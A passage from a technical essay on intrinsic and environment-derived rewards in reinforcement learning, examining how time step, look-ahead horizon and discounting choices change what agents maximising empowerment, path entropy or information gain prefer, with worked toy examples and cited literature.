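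The pendulum had no such action and still balanced. Its designers also couldn't have used these settings to make it pursue any goal they liked. Jung and colleagues concede that an agent maximising empowerment would not hold the pole at an arbitrary slant, even where the motor could keep it there. They consider balancing upright the natural task when no other is specified. The settings offer far less choice than a hand-written reward, but the researchers still used them to get the result they wanted.

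### Shorter steps

An agent in the ring room that presses one button per second produces 2 bits of action entropy per second. If it can press twice per second and each choice is equally free, it produces 4 bits per second. Halving the time step everywhere doubles the action entropy per second without favouring any continuing activity over another, so when action entropy is the only reward, the change mostly affects the reward's size.

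The time step matters more when the reward also depends on something that changes at its own rate. Suppose the random televisions are back in the end cells of the branching room, with a new picture each second, the weight β on the entropy of the next state is 0.4, and discounting is 0.99 per second. With one press per second, the agent chooses the branching room, which yields a little over 310 bits, compared with 200 for the ring room. Halving the step to allow two presses per second raises the ring room's total to about 399 bits but the branching room's to only about 318, because the pictures don't change any faster. The agent then chooses the ring room.

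Very short steps raise another problem. Suppose a cart on a rail moves left or right at one metre per second and can change direction at every step. The table shows what happens in one second. The third column gives the cart's typical distance (the standard deviation) from its starting point when its direction at each step is random.

| Step | Action entropy | Distance under random choice | Empowerment, perfect sensor | Empowerment, sensor rounds to 0.2 m |
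|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10 bits | 32 cm | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
| 0.01 s | 100 bits | 10 cm | 6.7 bits | 3.5 bits |
| 0.001 s | 1,000 bits | 3 cm | 10.0 bits | 3.5 bits |

As the steps get shorter, the agent earns more and more action entropy for choices that have less and less effect, because the pushes cancel out and the cart only trembles. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves a general version of this. If an agent picks a random action with a fixed probability at each step, its path approaches a completely predictable one as the step shrinks to zero. To keep the 32 cm spread with steps of a thousandth of a second, the cart would have to move at 10 metres per second.

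Tallec and colleagues restore the randomness by using pushes that change gradually, so each push lasts for a while in real time however short the step is. This removes the dependence on the step by introducing another time scale, because the designer has to choose how quickly the pushes fade.

### Merging actions with equal effects

The simplest remedy for copied buttons is to merge actions that have the same effect in a given state. This reduces the 16 buttons at each fork back to two moves without referring to anyone's preferred behaviour, but it requires a description of states that settles which effects count as the same. If the sensor records which button the agent pressed, all 16 buttons have different effects and none can be merged.

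Exact merging also fails with continuous controls. A motor that can produce any torque between −5 and 5 has infinitely many actions, and each may have a slightly different effect. Dividing the range into five levels allows 2.3 bits of action entropy per choice, and dividing it into 501 allows almost 9. Empowerment works better with continuous controls because noise makes the results of similar torques overlap, and actions with overlapping results add little to the score.

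Even in the two rooms, one has to decide whether to merge single presses or whole sequences. The four buttons in the ring room lead to four different cells, so merging single presses changes nothing, and the room keeps its 8 bits of path entropy over four presses. But its 256 sequences have only four end points. To make long look-aheads computationally feasible, Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps only one sequence for each end state when the world is deterministic. This leaves four sequences in the ring room (2 bits) and 16 in the branching room (4 bits), which reverses the ranking.

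Merging whole action sequences that end in the same state turns path entropy into empowerment, at least in a deterministic world. Someone who values only where the agent can end up will regard two routes to the same cell as copies. Under the maximum occupancy principle, having several routes is valuable in itself, so its supporters have no reason to accept this merging. The rule "merge actions with equal effects" doesn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the route is part of the effect.

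### The limits of the motors

A real robot has limited strength and reaction speed, and its designer could let these limits determine the action set, much as an animal's body determines what it senses. This is reasonable for an existing robot, and it rules out invented copies such as the 16 buttons, but a different motor can still reverse the agent's preferences.

Salge and colleagues found such reversals in a simulated pendulum. They approximated its motion with a set of independent channels, each of which carries one direction of control. With a limit P on the total power, empowerment is

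max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢPᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to P

Here σᵢ measures how strongly channel *i* affects the sensor compared with the noise. A weak motor should put all its power into the best channel, but a strong one gains more by using several. Suppose one position offers a single channel with σ = 9, and another offers two channels with σ = 4 each.

| Power limit | One strong channel | Two weaker channels |
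|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 2.60 bits | 3.17 bits |

The agent with the weak motor prefers the first position, and the one with the strong motor prefers the second. In the simulations, some settings of power and step length made the pendulum swing up and balance, while others made it keep swinging or rest at the bottom. Salge and colleagues explain that a strong motor can reach every relevant position from the bottom, so the agent doesn't need to go up.

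They also chose the form of the power limit because it made the calculation manageable. They consider a fixed range of accelerations more natural for a robot arm, but they knew of no direct way to calculate empowerment with such a range in the general case. So although the motor's limits are facts about the machine, the formula didn't represent them accurately.

Hardware also limits how short the time step can be. Tallec and colleagues note that cameras record a fixed number of frames per second and that motors can't respond instantly. One argument for choosing the shortest possible step is that an agent that can act every tenth of a second can imitate one that acts every second by repeating each action ten times, but not the reverse. Tallec and colleagues therefore expect that, in principle, shorter reaction times should only improve performance.

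This gives the missing reason to let the fastest possible event set the time step, at least for a given machine and a reward whose meaning doesn't change with the step. In the two rooms, it rules out holding a button for two or four presses. It is less convincing for action entropy, because a faster agent earns more of that reward just by making random movements more often.

### Letting the step shrink to zero

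A more ambitious solution is to define the reward in continuous time, so that the step would affect only the accuracy of the calculation. Tallec and colleagues prove that this works for an ordinary reward earned at a certain rate per second. Under suitable smoothness conditions, a policy's total value approaches a definite limit as the step shrinks.

Learning from such a reward is harder. Many programs use Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Let V(s) be the value of following the policy from the start. An action that lasts for a very short time δ barely changes the total, so

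Q(s, a) = V(s) + a difference proportional to δ

Suppose pushing right earns one more unit of reward per second than pushing left. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the two Q values differ by 0.1, and with steps of 0.001 seconds they differ by 0.001. If the program's estimates are wrong by 0.01, it can rank the actions in the first case but not in the second. In the limit as the step length goes to zero, Q contains no information about which action is better.

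The remedy, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1994, is to learn the difference divided by δ:

[Q(s, a) − V(s)] / δ → r + ∇V·F + V ln γ

The reward rate is r, F is the direction and speed of the state's movement under the action, and ∇V·F is the resulting rate of change in value. The last term is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions depends only on the first two. In the example, the difference between right and left is now one at every step length.

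Tallec and colleagues tested a program based on this idea on simulated control tasks, averaging five runs per setting. It performed reasonably at all step lengths on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", whereas a standard program got worse or more erratic on some tasks as the step shrank. On a running robot called Half-Cheetah, the new program's performance wasn't clearly independent of the step length either. Tallec and colleagues suggest that the robot can get stuck in poor ways of moving, such as on its head or back, which would break the smoothness assumption.

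Later work extends the theory but leaves it incomplete. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that comparing full distributions of possible totals, instead of their averages, slows the loss of information but does not prevent it. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some algorithms designed for averaged motion become biased when a real agent makes its random choices at separate moments. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) still describes a trade-off between methods that fit step-by-step data and methods whose action rankings persist in the continuous-time limit.

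These are mostly problems of estimation. Under an ordinary reward, the best policy may hardly depend on the time step once the step is short, even when a program fails to learn that policy. But a reward derived from the environment may have no limit as the step shrinks, and the cart shows that this can depend on the sensor. If the sensor has a fixed resolution, the cart's empowerment settles at 3.5 bits, so a step below a tenth of a second does no harm, which agrees with the rival view. If the sensor is perfect, empowerment grows without limit. Information gain can't do so if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, because the agent can't gain more information than it initially lacks.

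Action entropy per second grows without limit as the time step shrinks. Multiplying each step's action entropy by the step length keeps the total finite, and if the agent values nothing else, this only changes the scale of the reward. If the reward also includes the entropy of the next state, the designer has to decide how many bits of action entropy per second are worth one bit of next-state entropy. The continuous-time formula makes this an explicit weight, which the step length previously set implicitly.

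## How far ahead should the reward look?

The number of steps *n* in the empowerment formula is part of the reward itself, whereas discounting changes only how much each reward counts in a sum.

In the ring room, the agent can reach four cells after any number of presses, while in the branching room each of the first four presses doubles the number of cells it can reach. The table compares empowerment with two other rewards at the same look-ahead. In the last column, the agent doesn't know how the buttons are wired.

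| Presses looked ahead | Empowerment (ring / branching) | Path entropy (ring / branching) | Information gain (ring / branching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 1 bits | 2 / 1 bits | 2 / 1 bits |
| 2 | 2 / 2 bits | 4 / 2 bits | 3.6 / 2 bits |
| 3 | 2 / 3 bits | 6 / 3 bits | 4.6 / 3 bits |
| 4 | 2 / 4 bits | 8 / 4 bits | 4.6 / 4 bits |
| 10 | 2 / 4 bits | 20 / 4 bits | 4.6 / 4 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment enters the ring room if it looks one press ahead and the branching room if it looks three or more presses ahead. At two presses, it has no preference. Both rankings are correct, because the ring room offers more options for the next press and the branching room offers more for the next four.

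The other two rewards favour the ring room at every look-ahead, but only because of the details of these rooms. If each fork had eight buttons leading to eight new cells, the branching room's path entropy would grow by 3 bits with each press, up to 12 bits. The ring room would then overtake it only after the sixth press. If the original branching room had a fifth level, it would offer 5 bits of information to an agent that looks at least five presses ahead, more than the ring room's 4.6.

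### A maze at four look-aheads

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues used a 10 by 10 grid with walls between some cells to study the effect of *n*. The agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and its sensor shows which cell it is in. Nothing is random, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in *n* steps.

| Steps looked ahead | Lowest score | Highest score | Cells within reach |
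|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | About 23 to 85 |

The map of high and low scores changes with *n*. At one step, only the walls next to the agent matter. Salge and colleagues remark that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away would generally score the same as an agent in an open field. At ten steps, the best cells tend to be the central ones, which have a short average route to any other cell.

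Picking *n* to get this match with average distance assumes that the agent should be ready to travel anywhere. A longer look-ahead may suit such an agent, since a calculation over a few steps then reveals something about the whole maze. But Klyubin and colleagues add that average distance would be little help to an agent that has to avoid a predator.

The match is also unreliable. Salge and colleagues describe later work by Anthony and others, who found a similar relationship in random networks and in a world with a pushable box. The relationship did not hold when the box was too far away to fall within the agent's look-ahead. Salge and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out in which worlds it does hold.

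### When every state scores the same

The shortest route between two cells of the maze never visits a cell twice, so it takes at most 99 moves. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead can therefore reach every cell from every other, and each cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. This is the highest value any look-ahead can give, but because every cell has it, the agent gets no more reward by moving than by staying where it is.

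An agent whose sensor records every past action also gets equal scores, which in this maze are *n* log₂ 5 bits. Both results follow from a general limit on mutual information:

E ≤ the smaller of log₂ (number of action sequences) and log₂ (number of sensor readings)

A long look-ahead allows far more action sequences than there are cells, and every state can reach the limit set by the readings. A complete record of actions provides enough readings to tell all the sequences apart, so every state reaches the limit set by the sequences. A finite look-ahead is one way to set the limits that Salge and colleagues consider necessary.

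Some scores in the two rooms still differ however far the agent looks ahead, because the branching room has no way back. Its levels keep their four-step scores, which fall from 4 bits at the entrance to 0. In a predictable world where the agent can always stay put, two states end up with the same score once *n* is large enough if the agent can travel between them in both directions. With a very long look-ahead, scores therefore differ only between states where the agent can't make the trip both ways.

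### The time span of an entropic force

In the force proposed by Wissner-Gross and Freer, F = T ∇S(x, τ), the time span τ of the possible paths has the same role as *n*. If τ is very short, a particle in the middle of a wide box can't reach a wall, so the walls don't limit its paths and produce no force on it. In the simulation described in Physics Today, the particle moved to the centre of its box, which requires a τ long enough for its paths to reach the walls.

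The temperature T only multiplies the entropic force. If no other force acts, changing T alters how hard the particle is pushed but not in which direction. If another force competes, T sets how much path entropy counts relative to the other goal, so it can change the outcome. Suppose gravity pulls a ball down a slope with a force of 1 unit, and path entropy rises by 0.5 units per metre uphill. At T = 1 the uphill force is 0.5 units, so the ball rolls down, but at T = 4 it is 2 units, so the ball climbs.

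Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force is often zero whatever τ is. He considered systems that move in small steps:

next position = present position + f(present position) + noise

The function f contains all the ordinary physics, such as gravity. The entropy of a path is the sum of the average entropies of its steps. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance ν, each step has an entropy of

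½ log₂ (2πeν)

The function f shifts the centre of the bell curve but not its width, so it doesn't appear in this expression. If the noise is the same everywhere, paths from every starting point have the same total entropy, so no position is better than any other. Kappen wrote that all the published examples have this kind of noise, so the definition can't explain their behaviour.

Making the steps infinitely short doesn't solve the problem, because the path entropy then has no finite value. We can still measure how much the system's paths differ from those of a reference motion, and this difference does depend on the starting point. But Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify a reference motion, so someone would have to choose one.

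Kappen also considered whether the walls of the box could produce the force. He rejected this because the particle bounces off them elastically, which turns each path into a mirror image without changing the entropy. This argument seems to work only if the path includes the particle's velocity. If the path records only position and each random jolt moves the particle directly, then for a particle touching the wall, a 3 cm jolt into the wall and a 3 cm jolt away from it lead to the same place. Its next position has one bit less entropy than that of a particle in the open, so there would be a push away from the wall. Kappen allows that hidden variables could change his conclusion, and suggests that they may explain the simulations of tool use and cooperation. Whether the force exists can therefore depend on the state description as well as on τ.

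In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) objected that the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths is "only partially true", and listed the original force alongside one derived from a different thermodynamic model.

### One look-ahead or three?

Using a single number *n* leaves other choices about timing implicit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a generalised empowerment with three settings: how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and when it stops observing. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state. If it acts once and observes the whole path that follows, the formula gives a version of the causal entropic force that counts only the variety the agent can cause. If it acts once and observes only a much later state, the formula measures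 how much a small push grows.

Tiomkin and colleagues tested all three versions on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. Each version swung the pendulum up and balanced it, ordinary empowerment after about 13 seconds and the other two after about 10. This supports the rival view, since the three arrangements of acting and observing produced nearly the same behaviour. But every version looked half a second ahead in total, and the researchers also had to include sensor noise, which determines how finely the reward distinguishes between final states.

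They limited the motor's power because an agent with unlimited force can trivially reach any state of a controllable system. Similarly, the agent that looks 100 steps ahead in the maze can reach nearly any state.

### Looking back instead of ahead

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that infers what people want from the state in which a robot finds the world. In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it, and its owner, Alice, forgot to tell it not to break the vase. The vase is intact although Alice has been moving around the room, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it. The inferred reward comes from a person's preferences, so it isn't derived from the environment in the strict sense, but the method still has a time span that somebody must set.

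The robot assumes that Alice has acted for T steps and that she usually, but not always, picks the actions that suit her preferences best. For each set of preferences θ that she might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state it observes:

p(present state | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories of T steps

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely, taking into account how plausible each θ was beforehand. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified.

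The assumed value of T changes how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 5% chance of breaking it at each step. The vase would have about a 60% chance of surviving 10 steps, but only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. The robot can therefore infer little from an intact vase if T is 10, and a great deal if T is 100.

With tasks, a large T has the opposite effect. In one test world, the robot finds two apples in a basket near some apple trees. If Alice has been there only briefly, she probably wants apples, but if she has had 100 steps, she could have picked many more, so she can't care much about apples.

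Shah and colleagues tested the robot with wrong values of T. When T was too small, the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted, because one or two actions could serve many goals. When T was too large, it still learned what to avoid but got worse at inferring tasks. In another test world, a toy train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and the robot finds it running with one battery missing from the supply. If T is 100, Alice must have waited until step 98 to insert the battery, which hardly any preference would explain. Even with a wrong T, the robot did no worse than if it had followed only the specified reward. Shah and colleagues still call T an important parameter that "needs to be set appropriately", and warn that its moderate effect may be specific to their small grid worlds.

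Unlike the look-ahead in empowerment, this T is partly a matter of fact, because Alice moved in on a certain date and a robot could find out when. But the model also uses T as the number of steps that Alice plans ahead, and people have plans for the next minute and for the next decade. Shah and colleagues expect that a T too short to cover a whole plan could lead to bad inferences. No T would reveal some other preferences, such as wanting oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there.

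*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots. Checking every possible history is feasible only in small worlds, so its program learns to simulate actions backwards from the present state. Given a single state that resulted from a skill, the program could reproduce that skill.

### Candidates for a canonical look-ahead

An infinite look-ahead is arguably the most canonical choice, because nobody has to pick a number. It clearly separates the two rooms, giving the branching room 4 bits and the ring room 2, but it gives every cell in the maze the same score. It is also hard to compute. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that a program can't calculate a state's empowerment from the values of neighbouring states, as it can with path occupancy, so it has to check the long action sequences from every state separately.

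For continuous motion, Tiomkin and colleagues take a limit that replaces the number of options with a rate of growth. They measure how fast the effect of a small push grows, on average, over an infinitely long time. Such rates are called Lyapunov exponents, and the researchers adapt them to count only the pushes an agent can produce. The result is finite without a cut-off, but it may be of little use to an agent. In a pendulum without friction, two slightly different swings drift apart steadily, not exponentially, so the long-run rate is zero except at the upright position and on the swings that coast exactly up to it. The reward would therefore be flat around an agent hanging at the bottom and would not guide it upward. The version that balanced the pendulum looked only half a second ahead.

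The reward could also look ahead to the end of the agent's lifetime, which for an animal is at least a biological fact. But if an agent in the maze expects to live for more than 99 steps, every position again gets the same score. Empowerment also uses only the sensor reading after the last action, so an agent that looked ahead to its death would value only its control over the last thing it perceives. A lifetime suits knowledge seekers better, because they add up what they learn along the way. A robot's lifetime is itself a choice, because someone decides how large the battery is or when to switch the machine off. In the two rooms, an agent with one press left to live would enter the ring room, while an agent with three or more would enter the branching room.

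We could instead base the look-ahead on the world's own time scales. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment may start to differ between situations only after several steps, and in a simple machine we can work out roughly when this happens. If a frictionless pendulum one metre long gets a brief push, its angle half a second later changes about 2.3 times as much at the top as at the bottom. After a twentieth of a second, the difference is less than 1%. The top is more sensitive at both look-aheads, so a designer who chose a somewhat different value would still get a reward that favours the upright position. The rival view predicts this kind of robustness.

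But the two rooms have different time scales. Everything in the ring room can be reached in one press, while the branching room takes four. The ring room scores higher at a look-ahead of one press and the branching room scores higher at four, so the ranking depends on which room's time scale we use. Real robots have the same problem, since a joint moves in a fraction of a second and a battery runs down over hours. The time scales are facts, but we still have to choose between them. Even with three machines whose physics was well understood, Jung and colleagues found their look-aheads by trial and error.

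The last candidate is the *n* at which the states differ most. This doesn't favour any particular behaviour, and it avoids the flat scores that make a reward useless. But instead of choosing *n* directly, we have to choose how to measure the difference. In the maze, the gap between the best and worst cells is widest at two steps if we measure it in bits (2.12, compared with 1.91 at ten steps), but at ten steps if we count reachable cells (about 62, compared with 10 at two steps). Klyubin and colleagues published results for only four look-aheads, so another value of *n* might give a wider gap on either measure. We also have to decide which states to compare, and whether to use the extremes or the typical spread.

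Instead of choosing a single *n*, a designer might average the scores for all of them, but that requires choosing weights. If each further press gets half the weight of the one before, the ring room averages 2 bits and the branching room about 1.9, so the agent enters the ring room. If it gets 90% of the weight of the one before, the branching room averages about 3.4 bits and the agent enters it instead.

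## Can discounting be removed or derived?

An agent that collects a reward at every step has to add the rewards up, and the total depends on how much weight each one gets. Under geometric discounting, a reward *t* steps away has the weight γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. General discounting allows any list of weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on with a finite sum. The value of the rewards from step *k* onwards is then

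V(k) = Σ γᵢrᵢ / Σ γᵢ, with both sums starting at i = k

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. For geometric discounting this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up, which gives 14 steps for γ = 0.95. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows any leftover share, and a share of 1% gives 90 steps for the same γ. Because γ sets the horizon indirectly, Hutter calls it an illusion that geometric discounting needs no lifetime or cut-off.

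Suppose the agent in the two-room example receives the four-step empowerment of its current cell as a reward at every step. In the ring room, it receives 2 bits per step forever, for a total of 2/(1 − γ). In the branching room, it receives 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits and then nothing, for a total of 4 + 3γ + 2γ² + γ³.

| γ | Effective horizon | Ring room | Branching room | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
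| 0.5 | 1 step | 4 bits | 6.13 bits | Branching room |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 20 bits | 9.05 bits | Ring room |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 200 bits | 9.90 bits | Ring room |

Setting the two totals equal and multiplying by 1 − γ gives γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = 2, so the preference reverses at γ ≈ 0.74. Each cell has the same score in every row. An agent that heads for the cell with the highest four-step empowerment enters the branching room, while one that adds up the same scores with γ above about 0.74 enters the ring room.

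### The length of a step

The meaning of a per-step discount factor depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose the agent presses one button per second and γ is 0.8. The ring room is worth 10 bits and the branching room 8.19, so the agent enters the ring room. The programmer then divides each second into two steps. The agent still presses once per second, but it collects the score of its cell twice. If γ stays at 0.8, the ring room is still worth 10 bits but the branching room is worth 12.60, so the agent enters the branching room instead.

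Converting the discount factor to match the step length removes the dependence on the step. A factor of γ per second becomes γ^δ for a step of δ seconds, so 0.8 per second becomes about 0.894 per half-second. The ring room then wins at both step lengths. However, someone still has to supply the factor per second.

### What a halted process is worth

The branching room's total includes an infinite series of zeros for the time in the end cell. These zeros follow from the empowerment formula as long as the robot keeps running there. If the robot switches off in the end cell, there is no reading to score, so the programmer has to enter a value.

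Let that value be *h* bits per step. At γ = 0.9, the branching room is worth 9.05 + 6.56*h* bits, which exceeds the ring room's 20 bits when *h* is above 1.67. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 6.13 + 0.125*h* bits, and the agent changes doors only if *h* is below −17. The value of being switched off can therefore determine a patient agent's choice but has little effect on an impatient one's.

Zero is a reasonable value for the empowerment of a robot that is off, because the robot controls nothing. Zero works less well for other rewards, such as the entropy of a continuous position. This entropy can be negative, so an agent rewarded for it would sometimes gain by switching itself off. If the programmer applied the entropy formula to the motionless robot instead of assigning zero, the value would be minus infinity, and the agent would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid switching off.

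### Moving the weights into the environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to measure an agent's success across all computable environments without a free parameter. They compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer catches up at cycle 640. With geometric discounting, the explorer counts as the better agent only if γ is above about 0.998. They conclude that geometric discounting only expresses the relative weight of early and late rewards as a parameter, without solving the problem of how to weigh them.

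One way to remove discounting is to admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The undiscounted sum of rewards is then always finite, and any preference about timing is already part of the rewards the environment gives.

In the example of the two rooms, the ring room's total is infinite, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't make it finite. Its rewards have to shrink over time, and someone still has to choose how fast. If each reward is half the previous one, the ring room totals 4 bits, less than the branching room's 10. If each is 90% of the previous one, the ring room totals 20 bits. Dividing all the scores by 20 satisfies the limit in both cases, but the door to the branching room is better in the first case and the door to the ring room is better in the second.

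Legg and Hutter's rule makes more sense for their purpose, because they average over environments with every kind of timing. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call the approach elegant and note that it permits far more complex preferences about time than a list of weights does. They add that a discount gives the person in charge "an explicit way to adjust the myopia of the agent". According to the relocation claim, a hidden parameter can make this kind of adjustment.

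One environment-derived reward, information gain, has a bounded expected total without discounting, because an agent can't expect to gain more information than it initially lacks. Suppose the agent doesn't know the wiring and the branching room has a fifth level. The branching room offers slightly more information in total than the ring room, but it gives only one bit per press, while the ring room gives most of its information in the first two presses. With discounting, the agent prefers the ring room if γ is below about 0.93 and the branching room if γ is above that. Without discounting, it prefers the branching room, and the justification for using the undiscounted total doesn't depend on either door.

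Two difficulties remain. Without a discount, the agent has no reason to learn something now rather than a million steps later. Under a universal prior, the initial uncertainty is also infinite, because the weights 2^(−K(ν)) shrink too slowly for their entropy to be finite. Leike and Hutter avoid this with a fixed lifetime *m*, which is another parameter to set.

### Average reward

Another way to avoid a discount is to average the rewards over the first *m* steps and let *m* grow without limit. The ring room averages 2 bits per step. The branching room gives only 10 bits in total, so its average falls to zero as *m* grows, and the agent enters the ring room.

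The average weights all steps equally, but no finite stretch of time affects it. If the branching room had a billion more levels, it would give a reward of 4 bits at nearly every step for a billion steps, and its average would still be zero. The same problem affects learning. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a long exposition of AIXI, explains that an agent can follow any policy for the first *k* cycles and the best one afterwards, and in simple environments its average will be the same as if it had followed the best policy from the start.

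The average may also not exist. Suppose the rewards come in alternating runs of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the last: a single one, two zeros, four ones, eight zeros and so on. The average then swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

Hutter proved that, for any weights that never increase from one step to the next, if the average reward has a limit and the discounted value V(k) has a limit as *k* grows, the two limits are equal. This seems to favour the rival view, since the choice of discount then makes no difference in the very long run. But the theorem applies only to V long after the door has locked. An agent in the corridor is still at the beginning, where at γ = 0.5 V is 2 bits for the ring room and 3.06 bits for the branching room.

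An unlimited horizon can also make an agent postpone its reward forever. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a job in which √*l* consecutive days of work earn *l* days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. If it alternated between two days of work and four days of holiday, it would get only about 73 days off. The longer it expects to live, the longer it should work first, so an agent with an unlimited lifetime never stops working and never receives any reward.

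### A horizon that grows with age

Hutter recommends weights of 1/k², where *k* is the number of steps since the agent started. With the similar weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the sum from step *k* onwards is exactly 1/k. The sum from step 2*k* onwards is half that, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age. This avoids choosing a fixed time scale, and Hutter finds it appealing that people of age *k* seem to plan for perhaps the next *k* years.

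The agent's choice of door now depends on when it reaches the corridor. The ring room's V is always 2 bits. The branching room's V is 2.72 bits if the agent chooses at step 1, 2.10 at step 2 and 1.72 at step 3. The agent therefore enters the branching room if it chooses at step 1 or 2, and the ring room if it chooses later. Somebody must decide whether the agent's age counts from the day the robot was built or from its last restart.

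The exponent is also a choice. With weights of k^(−1−ε), the effective horizon is about (2^(1/ε) − 1) times the agent's age, so it equals the agent's age for ε = 1, three times its age for ε = 0.5 and 1,023 times its age for ε = 0.1. The comparison with human planning favours ε = 1, but evidence about how people behave can't make that value canonical.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favors a more radical option, the universal discount 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number *k*. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, so the agent is about as farsighted as a finite sum permits. But program lengths depend on the reference machine, so this discount replaces one hidden parameter with another. The weights are also uneven. A reward at step 1,048,576 (2²⁰) would count for more than a reward at most of the nearby steps, because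 a short program can print that number.

The same work does not settle which horizon to use. It suggests that any very large and simply described lifetime might work, such as 2^(2^16) steps, but says that the horizon could turn out to be a central problem for AIXI or for planning in general. In the two rooms, the ring room is better for every lifetime of six steps or more, which supports the idea that any very large lifetime would work. In the job with holidays, however, an agent with the suggested lifetime would work for about 2^32,768 days before its first day off.

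Later theory still takes the discounting scheme or time horizon as given. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a specified time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, but not to Hutter's 1/k² weights, which shrink more slowly. Orseau's proof holds for a class of horizon functions, which makes his guarantee more robust but means the proof can't single out one horizon.

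### Plans that the agent will keep

Some discounts make an agent abandon its plans. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + *n*) for a delay of *n* days, produces this pattern. At first, the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23. Thirty days later they are worth 55 and 100, so the preference reverses.

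A fixed look-ahead can do worse. Suppose an agent may collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one always plans to collect at the next step. When that step comes, the reward at the following one is larger, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 waits for two steps and collects 3/4.

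Lattimore and Hutter call a discount time-consistent if the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed. They prove that a discount is time-consistent exactly when the weights used at any later time are proportional to the original ones. If the relative weight of two dates changed, an agent offered a suitable pair of rewards on those dates would prefer one in advance and the other later. Proportional weights prevent this, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

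Suppose also that a reward's weight d(*n*) depends only on its delay *n*. Today, the weights of rewards *n* and *n* + 1 steps away have the ratio d(*n* + 1)/d(*n*). One step later, both rewards are a step closer and the ratio is d(*n*)/d(*n* − 1). Consistency requires the two ratios to be equal for every *n*, so each weight is a constant multiple of the one before. This is geometric discounting, which Robert Strotz showed in 1955 to be the only possibility.

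This argument has the right form for a canonical choice, since it doesn't specify what the agent should pursue. It fixes the shape of the discount but not the value of γ. An agent with γ = 0.5 keeps to its plan for the branching room as firmly as one with γ = 0.9 keeps to its plan for the ring room. If the weights can depend on the date as well as the delay, the argument doesn't fix the shape either. Any list of weights, including a fixed lifetime or Hutter's 1/k², is then consistent as long as the agent never revises it.

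Lattimore and Hutter also show that the most an agent can lose by changing its mind is limited by how much its weights change along the way, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ, do little harm. An agent with a seriously inconsistent discount could treat its later selves as opponents in a game and plan around them. In the example with the growing reward, that game has two solutions, and we again have to choose between them. In one, the agent collects 1/2 immediately, and in the other it waits a step for 2/3.

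### Treating all times alike

The philosopher Frank Ramsey judged discounting "future enjoyments" ethically indefensible, as Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) recall in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* He objected that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. This objection does not apply to an agent that collects bits, which wrongs nobody by preferring early ones. But a bit of information gained on Tuesday is as large as one gained on Monday, so a reward meant to reflect no one's preferences should arguably weigh them equally. The canonical choice would then be γ = 1, if an agent could use it.

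For a finite lifetime it can, by simply adding up the rewards. For endless streams of rewards, economists have proved that equal treatment conflicts with other plausible conditions. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied how far such conditions force a preference for earlier rewards. The impossibility theorem that grew out of his work says that no complete ranking of infinite streams can satisfy these three:

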